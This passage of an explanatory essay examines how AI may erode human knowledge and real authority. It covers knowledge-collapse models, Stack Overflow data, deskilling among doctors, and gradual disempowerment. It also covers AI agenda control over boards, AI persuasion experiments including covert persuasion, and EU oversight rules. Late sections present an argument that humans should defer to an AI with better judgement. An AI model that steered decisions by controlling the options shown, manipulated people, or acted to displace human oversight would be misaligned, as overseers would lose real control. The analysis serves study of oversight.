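In the table, decisions improve until accuracy reaches about 0.43 and then get worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for welfare once knowledge has settled at the high level. They measure welfare as the value of people's decisions minus the burden of their effort. Under a mild condition, welfare never rises again once it has started to fall. Further improvements add little when the advice is already good, but each further loss of general knowledge does more damage when that knowledge is scarce.

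This result doesn't require a tipping point. Even with an elasticity below 4, welfare eventually falls towards zero as AI accuracy increases without limit.

The best accuracy can also be close to the accuracy that causes collapse. In very large communities with an elasticity just above 4, the best accuracy is about 80% of the level that causes collapse, and the two are closer when the elasticity is higher. A regulator aiming for the best accuracy would have little room for error.

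The paper proposes adding noise to the AI's advice. A regulator would first suppress the advice completely until general knowledge recovered, and then cap its accuracy permanently. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes both phases as necessary in general. But in the paper, a society that still has enough general knowledge can skip the first phase, and one that has lost too much can't recover even without AI.

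Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone could enforce such a cap, because no company wants to make its own product worse and countries would have to agree on a limit. They prefer the model's other remedy, sharing human knowledge more effectively. In the model, this always raises welfare, but with steeply diminishing returns. In very large communities, each doubling of the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the collapse level by the same fixed amount.

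### Whether people would really stop learning

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the model depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. It probably varies a lot between occupations. Doctors have to pass exams and can lose their licences or be sued, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because an AI gives good answers. Someone who writes code as a hobby has fewer reasons to keep learning.

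They propose measuring how people's public contributions change as different teams adopt AI at different times. This would be useful, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't directly reveal the model's elasticity. It would measure how people respond to AI, whereas the critical value of 4 refers to how they respond to the reward for effort. A low elasticity would also remove only the tipping point, and knowledge would still decline as AI improved.

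Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone as identical and has no overlapping generations. In real societies, older people with decades of experience often teach and correct others. Because they don't do this to solve a problem of their own, AI advice gives them little reason to stop. Robbins argues that even a small, steady contribution from such people would keep knowledge from reaching zero.

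This is mathematically correct, but today's experts were once beginners. If beginners stop learning now, there will be far fewer experts in forty years. Older experts could therefore delay a collapse by a generation, but they could prevent it only if someone kept training their successors. Robbins's proposal to create senior posts for checking and correcting AI output might help, because it would give younger people a career to train for.

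People might also start learning again when the AI's answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying may not make a population better off, because copiers learn nothing new about a changing world. The paradox persisted when people could copy from an AI, but disappeared when they could relearn for themselves after copying failed.

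In the collapse model, people have less reason to relearn as general knowledge disappears, because their own effort achieves less without it. But scarcity could also make general knowledge more valuable to the few people who still have it. If a country had only a dozen pathologists left, hospitals would pay them a great deal, and some students would train to join them. The model leaves out this incentive because nobody in it can earn money from general knowledge. That is one of its weakest assumptions, at least for professions where expertise is easy to recognise.

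### If AI produces general knowledge itself

AI may also make up for some of the general knowledge that people stop producing. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions are available to every biologist. They add that AI can help people share what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI discoveries in an extension on "synthetic data", in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, so knowledge can no longer end up at zero. Their equation implies that even if people made no effort, an AI adding 1% of the maximum stock each period would keep knowledge at about 10% of the maximum, and an AI adding 100% would keep it at about 62%.

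They prove that more accurate advice still lowers general knowledge in this extension. But the proof holds the rate of AI discovery fixed as advice becomes more accurate, and a more capable AI will probably be better at both. If its discoveries grew fast enough to outweigh the lost human effort, general knowledge would increase as AI improved, and both the collapse and the fall in welfare could disappear. A low elasticity would remove only the tipping point, so AI discovery is the more serious challenge to the result.

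How serious the problem is depends on the field. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check them, as in games and formal proofs, and the mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence of this than the examples they had. They expect AI to add less where checking is slow or expensive, as in much of medicine.

Discoveries by AI would preserve knowledge, but humans might not keep a role. If an AI system both discovered how diseases work and understood each patient, doctors could stop learning medicine without harming anyone. Patients would benefit, but this would be cognitive centralisation.

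### Whether collapse would undermine centralisation too

In the original paper's equations, the AI's accuracy is a fixed number that stays the same even after human knowledge has disappeared. But AI systems learned most of what they know from people, so a collapse of human knowledge might damage a central AI as well. Kallel and El Louadi describe such a loop, in which the loss of general knowledge makes the AI's advice less reliable.

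In the model, the advice becomes worthless only because nobody has the general knowledge to use it. The assumption that people need this knowledge makes sense when an AI describes a patient's condition to a doctor, but much less when the AI chooses the treatment, because a patient can benefit from the right tablet without knowing how it works. The model shows how shared roles could fail, but we can learn little from it about an AI that has both kinds of knowledge and acts on them itself.

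Centralisation would fail in this way only if the AI's own knowledge deteriorated. That could happen if the world changed and nobody supplied new observations, or if the AI learned increasingly from its own output. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people who can do the work themselves, use AI or do nothing. In their model, as AI systems retrain on AI-generated material, they lose the rarer parts of what people once wrote and perform worse, and people can end up worse off than before AI existed.

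An AI that could run its own experiments would largely avoid both problems, and society could manage without the discoveries people would have made. With a weak AI, people keep learning because they have to. The most dangerous AI is therefore one that is good enough to stop people learning but can't replace what they would have learned.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

The best-known evidence that people are contributing less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own data:

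| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the earlier decline, which people often blame on the site's strict moderation.

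del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect. They compared Stack Overflow with two mathematics sites, because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics, and with Russian and Chinese programming sites, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in those countries. Within six months, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Beginners and experts both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the site wasn't losing only its worst material.

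Later evidence suggests that the number of easy questions fell most. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied over two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used AI to grade the difficulty of a sample about the programming language Python. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI had plenty of material to learn from.

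Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but this is true only of its share of questions. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025. More encouragingly, Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions combining topics in new ways rose by about 1,672 a month after ChatGPT's release. But that study's data end in 2023, and the whole site received fewer than 1,672 questions in July 2026.

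In some places, people still ask each other for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities for practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts don't seem to have hidden a large decline in human-written ones, although the tools used to detect AI text missed many AI-written comments.

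They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and found apparent effects as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% relative to hobby communities after the release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. This is a good reason to doubt small estimates from other sites. A 92% fall in three years is much harder to explain as the continuation of an old trend, although part of it may be due to people leaving because others have left.

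Fewer questions on Stack Overflow don't always mean less shared knowledge. If a thousand beginners ask ChatGPT how to write a loop, the public loses nothing, because the answer has been on Stack Overflow for years. If a programmer and an AI solve a new problem in a private chat, the solution exists but other people can't find it. Shared knowledge is lost outright only when nobody solves the problem or nobody keeps the solution. Question counts can't distinguish these cases. A better test would be to check whether solutions to common faults in software released since 2024 appear anywhere in public.

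Private chats may also help one company become the dominant source of knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that conversations with an AI belong to the company that runs it. That company can learn from them while its rivals have less and less public material to learn from. The knowledge would then survive, but one company would control it.

Programming is also a poor guide to other fields. An AI system can often test code by running it, so AI could replace the knowledge that people no longer share more easily in programming than in most other fields. A similar decline in doctors' reports of unusual cases would be more worrying, but the evidence from medicine so far is about individual skill.

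### Whether doctors lose skills

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues that started much of this debate. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In 1,443 procedures without AI, 19 Polish doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

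A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
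| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed clearly from where they had started. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

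The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when they worked without it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

That would only partly reassure a hospital that plans to use AI permanently. Its doctors would be in the same position as the doctors in Poland, and if the AI failed, they would have to rely on their own skills with no time to practise first.

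### Whether beginners learn at all

All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an existing skill, from never-skilling, in which they never learn it because AI does the work that would have taught them, and mis-skilling, in which they learn the AI's mistakes. Never-skilling is the greatest danger to a lasting division of roles, because people who have never had a skill can't recover it by practising for a few weeks.

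AI can also teach skills that people keep when it is switched off. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which trainee surgeons practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot. The AI showed one group the path an expert's instruments would take, but the trainees still had to make the movements themselves. In the final test, without this guidance, that group did better than the other trainees on six key measures.

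People may learn less when the AI does the work for them. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which some people wrote essays with a language model and others without help. Most of those who used the model couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. The experiment was small and short, so it is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

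Schools can require students to do some work without AI, and medical regulators can do the same for trainee doctors. These rules would matter most in the situation the collapse model describes, where AI could teach people very well but they no longer see enough benefit in learning.

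## Who decides when AI knows more

Even if doctors and officials keep learning, an AI system may come to know far more than they do. The health board would keep its legal powers, but whether it stayed in charge would depend on how much control comes from the right to decide and how much from knowing what to do.

### Why people approve what they can't assess

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can hold the right to decide and still have little control. In their model, a principal, such as a company's owner, has formal authority, and an agent, such as a manager, proposes a project. The possible projects look the same to anyone who hasn't studied them, and at least one would be very harmful. If the principal has studied them, she picks the one she likes best. Otherwise, she does better to accept the agent's proposal than to choose blindly,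 as long as their aims are close enough. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could overrule him at any time.

Suppose the health board can assess 10% of the AI's proposals on its own, and the AI always makes a well-informed proposal. The board itself then decides only those 10%, and the AI's view prevails in the other 90%, even though the board members sign every decision.

How well this works for the board depends on how often the AI's preferred option is also the one the board would choose if it were fully informed. Call this share s, and call the share of proposals that the board can assess q. In the simplest version of the model, the board gets its best option in this share of decisions:

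q + (1 − q) × s

When q is 10%, the result is 95.5% if s is 95% and 55% if s is 50%, so a board that can check very little depends almost entirely on the AI sharing its aims.

Better AI also gives the board less reason to check. If the AI has a well-informed proposal in a share p of cases, the benefit of extra checking is proportional to 1 − p × s. With s at 80%, raising p from 50% to 100% lowers this figure from 0.6 to 0.2, which cuts the benefit by two thirds. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency have a similar effect, as when a board has 400 decisions to make by Friday.

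Their reasons for handing over formal authority as well mostly concern human employees. A manager works harder on a proposal if her boss can't overrule it, and may accept lower pay in return for more freedom. These incentives don't apply to an AI system, so the health service would gain little by giving the AI a legal right to decide, except where decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. If control passes to AI, people will probably still be formally approving the decisions.

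The right to refuse is still useful. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole show that an uninformed principal can sometimes withhold approval until the agent proves that a proposal isn't harmful. The board could refuse to sign any budget until the AI showed, with figures an auditor could check, that every town would still be within an hour of an emergency department. This works only for dangers that the board has thought of and that somebody can verify.

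### Why few overrides can mean two things

One suggested warning sign is a fall in how often people override AI. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, proposes tracking it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, three very different boards could all override the AI in 2% of decisions:

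| Proposals the board can assess | AI prefers the board's best option | Board overrides the AI | Board gets its best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| 50% | 96% | 2% | 98% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |

The first board rarely overrides because it rarely needs to. The third rarely overrides because it can't tell when it should.

Even a board that studies a proposal carefully may have less control than the model implies, because it may see only the options the AI chose to present. Boudreaux calls this agenda control. For example, if the AI offered three budgets that all closed the same rural clinic, the members might debate which was best without realising that the clinic could stay open.

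In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes the same problem in hiring and lending. A recruiter makes the final choice from a shortlist, but the AI has already excluded the other applicants. Bader recommends that companies record what a system ranked, filtered out and set as the default, and who approved the result. These records would help the health board more than a count of its overrides, if somebody had time to read them.

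### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a related argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever lived in a society whose institutions didn't need people.

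A health service treats a bus driver's bad back partly because the region needs her to drive the bus and pay taxes. If AI drove the buses and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Voters could still demand that she be treated, but they would have less bargaining power if the region refused.

Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision is slower and has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from each other. This can happen without any AI seeking power or any person wanting the result. Economic power also brings influence over policy, so people who lose influence in the economy lose it in politics too.

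Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. Politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even food and energy because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use.

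Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their taxpayers less, and tend to give citizens less influence. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. So existing institutions may outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for a while. But even an oil state still needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A government with AI-controlled security forces wouldn't have that constraint, and there is no historical precedent for how it would behave.

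### Who would lose power

The main objection is that some people would keep their power. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, if wages ended, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and then agree to prevent it.

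The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power among people as a much bigger danger. Their guess is that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it relies heavily on formal authority. A shareholder who can't follow what her company's AI systems are doing is in the same position as the health board. Her property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. In Britain, officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money.

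But the example of the king also supports the critics. English kings lost much of their power to other humans, through civil war and revolution. Today's leaders would probably fight to keep theirs too. On either view, most people lose influence, and the disagreement is mainly about whether a small group keeps it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance and describe only changes that reinforce one another. Movements form, companies and governments respond, and countries diverge. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

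Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that it is hard to organise because losing power in one area weakens people in the others. Jedlička is probably right that serious opposition will come, but its success would depend on timing, because people have the most bargaining power before they urgently need it. A nurses' strike can close a hospital today, but it would achieve very little once the hospital could replace the nurses with AI and robots.

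The notes argue instead that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. This is more convincing for unemployment, which anyone can see, than for the loss of judgement, because a board that slowly loses the ability to assess proposals also loses the ability to notice the decline.

### Influence over what people believe

Power includes the ability to change people's minds, which can prevent resistance. The health board's freedom to reject the AI's budget gives it less power if the AI can talk the board's members into almost anything.

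Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI is better at this than skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table compares the changes with those of participants who chatted about something non-political:

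| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. This practice narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

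The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. So a board member who finds the AI convincing has learned very little about whether it is right.

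The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

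### Hidden persuasion and open persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to talk with someone who wanted to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the less obvious danger of covert persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

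Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is much better evidence about everyday use than a paid conversation. A 1-point shift could still decide a very close election if one company's assistant pushed most voters in the same direction. But the experiment covered only one policy and one way of persuading people, and didn't test an assistant that left inconvenient facts out of its answers on every subject for years.

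AI persuasion also shows little sign so far of changing politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that it works outside studies, even though every political campaign can use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them.

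Voters can ignore a chatbot's political opinions, but a health board that asks an AI system to recommend and defend a budget has chosen to discuss it with the system. The board may vote soon afterwards, so it hardly matters that the conversation's persuasive effect would fade within months. Board members know more about health budgets than most people, which should protect them a little. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

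Warnings can help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed some participants the chatbot's exact instructions. It found that disclosing the intention to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, even on issues chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them.

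By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). This requirement is closer to a label than to a disclosure of the system's goals.

### The owners of a dominant source

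If millions of people get their answers from one AI system, its owner can influence all of them at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access wouldn't prevent this. Even if two rival campaigns used the same model, the company that built it could still decide which positions the model would argue for.

A hospital that rents an AI system has a similar problem. It has formal authority over its patients' care, but it gets most of its knowledge from a system that remains under the owner's formal authority. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves out, such as when to update the model and which treatments to list first when the evidence is evenly balanced.

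Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows in unusual detail who would control an AI company, though Anthropic isn't the dominant supplier. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and they could do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

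This structure could protect the company's safety aims from shareholders who wanted faster profits. It would also let a handful of founders and trustees control a source that whole health services might rely on, and neither patients nor governments would have a vote. Aghion and Tirole's distinction applies inside the company too, because founders who can't follow what their own models are doing have the votes but not full control.

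A hospital that distrusts its supplier can switch to another, but the option to switch protects it less if it can't tell that the supplier's advice has become biased.

### Legal duties of human oversight

European law has rules that protect both kinds of authority. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that this is widely read as requiring a person in the decision chain. They call such a person a gate, because nothing takes effect until she acts. Someone who must sign off on a decision is still a gate even if signing becomes routine, so this rule can protect formal authority without protecting real authority.

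Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to give human overseers real authority over AI systems. Baum and Laux interpret it as requiring overseers who can change what a system would otherwise do and are prepared well enough to do so effectively. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that organisations using high-risk systems must ensure that these overseers are competent.

But these duties don't apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July 2026 law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the health service's diagnostic system. An AI system that only drafted the regional budget might not count as high-risk.

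The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what compliance means in practice. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has mostly postponed this problem without fixing it.

Even a well-enforced duty to check an AI has limits, because a law can't make people understand the AI. Suppose the duty led the board to hire enough analysts to assess 30% of proposals instead of 10%. If the AI prefers the board's best option 80% of the time, the board would get its best option in 86% of decisions instead of 82%. The AI's view would still prevail in the 70% of decisions that the board couldn't assess.

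The Act places competitors inside the EU under the same duty, so a hospital that pays for proper oversight won't lose out to a nearby one that skips it. But the Act can't stop a country outside the EU from dropping human review. Raposo notes that supporters presented the July changes partly as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness, so outside pressure already seems to affect the rules.

### Promises by AI companies

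In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This mainly protects formal authority. It would guarantee that the health board could stop the AI, but the board would still need to know when to do so. The code is also a draft that Microsoft hasn't yet used in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

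Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its general-access models, puts safety first when a model's aims conflict, because today's models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone realising it. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. This priority also protects people's formal right to correct the AI. The constitution is also meant to give the models good values, which could benefit the health board by making the AI more likely to share the board's aims. But it wouldn't increase the proportion of proposals that the board could assess for itself.

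The constitution's argument for human control doesn't depend on people knowing more than AI. It would weaken if researchers found a reliable way to check a model's values, and the constitution's reference to the current phase allows for this possibility.

Either company could keep its promise even if no rival made one, but it might lose customers. Some would switch, for example, if a competitor's model finished tasks that Microsoft's model abandoned. Others might prefer a model that stops when told to, especially hospitals and banks that can be sued. Competition therefore favours the right to stop an AI more than it favours careful human review, because review is a daily expense and a stop button costs very little until somebody uses it.

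### An international agreement

If every major power promised to keep humans in control of AI, much of the pressure from rivals would disappear. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His speech proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue in 2027 while it leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

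The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. A general commitment to oversight would protect formal authority, but the disclosures and independent checks could do more for real authority because they would give governments information that didn't come from the AI system or its owner.

It is the only one of these measures designed to bring in rival countries, but it is still a proposal. If China or the United States refused to join, the others would still have to choose between keeping people involved and keeping up with rivals. Even if both joined, each would need to check whether the other was complying. An inspector could confirm that an official had signed every decision, but would find it far harder to confirm that the official had understood them.

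### Whether people should defer to a better judge

All these measures assume that people ought to stay in control. There is a serious philosophical argument against that:

1. The board should choose whatever is best for the people of the region.
2. The AI is more reliable than the board at finding out what that is.
3. When the members replace the AI's judgement with their own, they usually make the result worse.
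4. So they should follow the AI.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. The notes on gradual disempowerment apply the same idea to AI. They describe human decision-makers as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and warn that not handing control to an AI with the right aims could be a grave mistake.

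People don't always lose power when they follow better advice. A patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribes gets more of what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly holds that deference isn't harmful in itself but becomes disempowering when it leads people to believe false things or make value judgements that aren't really their own.

The second premise is much easier to defend where the board can check the results. The board can compare the AI's past forecasts of stroke admissions with what happened, and if they were better than its own, it should use them. But it has no correct answer to check against when choosing between hip operations and a stroke unit, and the persuasion experiments show that a convincing argument is weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

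Even if the AI were more reliable about everything, that alone wouldn't give it the right to decide. David Estlund makes this point about human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to choose his meals. Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly.

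Public decisions also need somebody who can answer for them. A man who must wait another year for a new hip can ask the board's members why they chose the stroke unit, and vote against them if he finds their reasons bad. If they chose it because an AI recommended it, and nobody understood why it did, their approval does very little to make the decision accountable to him. The argument from legitimacy therefore requires people to have some real authority, not just a ceremonial role.

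But the members don't have to know everything the AI knows. They could decide how many extra weeks of waiting they would accept to prevent one death from stroke, and let the AI work out the budget from that. This would leave the central value judgement with people, as long as the AI described the consequences honestly. Dividing the work this way would be harder with hundreds of trade-offs, many of which the members would never have thought about.

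Voters might also choose to let the AI decide. That would be hard to call illegitimate if they understood the choice and could change their minds later. But to change their minds for good reasons, they would need some way to find out that the AI was failing them.

Assessing 10% of proposals could be enough for this, if the board picked them at random and reached its own view before seeing the AI's. Out of 400 decisions, the board would study 40. An AI that preferred the option the board thought best 98% of the time would disagree with it about once in those 40, and one that did so 80% of the time would disagree about eight times. The board would still have no view of its own on the other 360 decisions, but it would have evidence about whether to trust the AI with them. If the board could assess only the easiest tenth, or if the AI chose which cases it saw, the board would learn very little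 about the rest.
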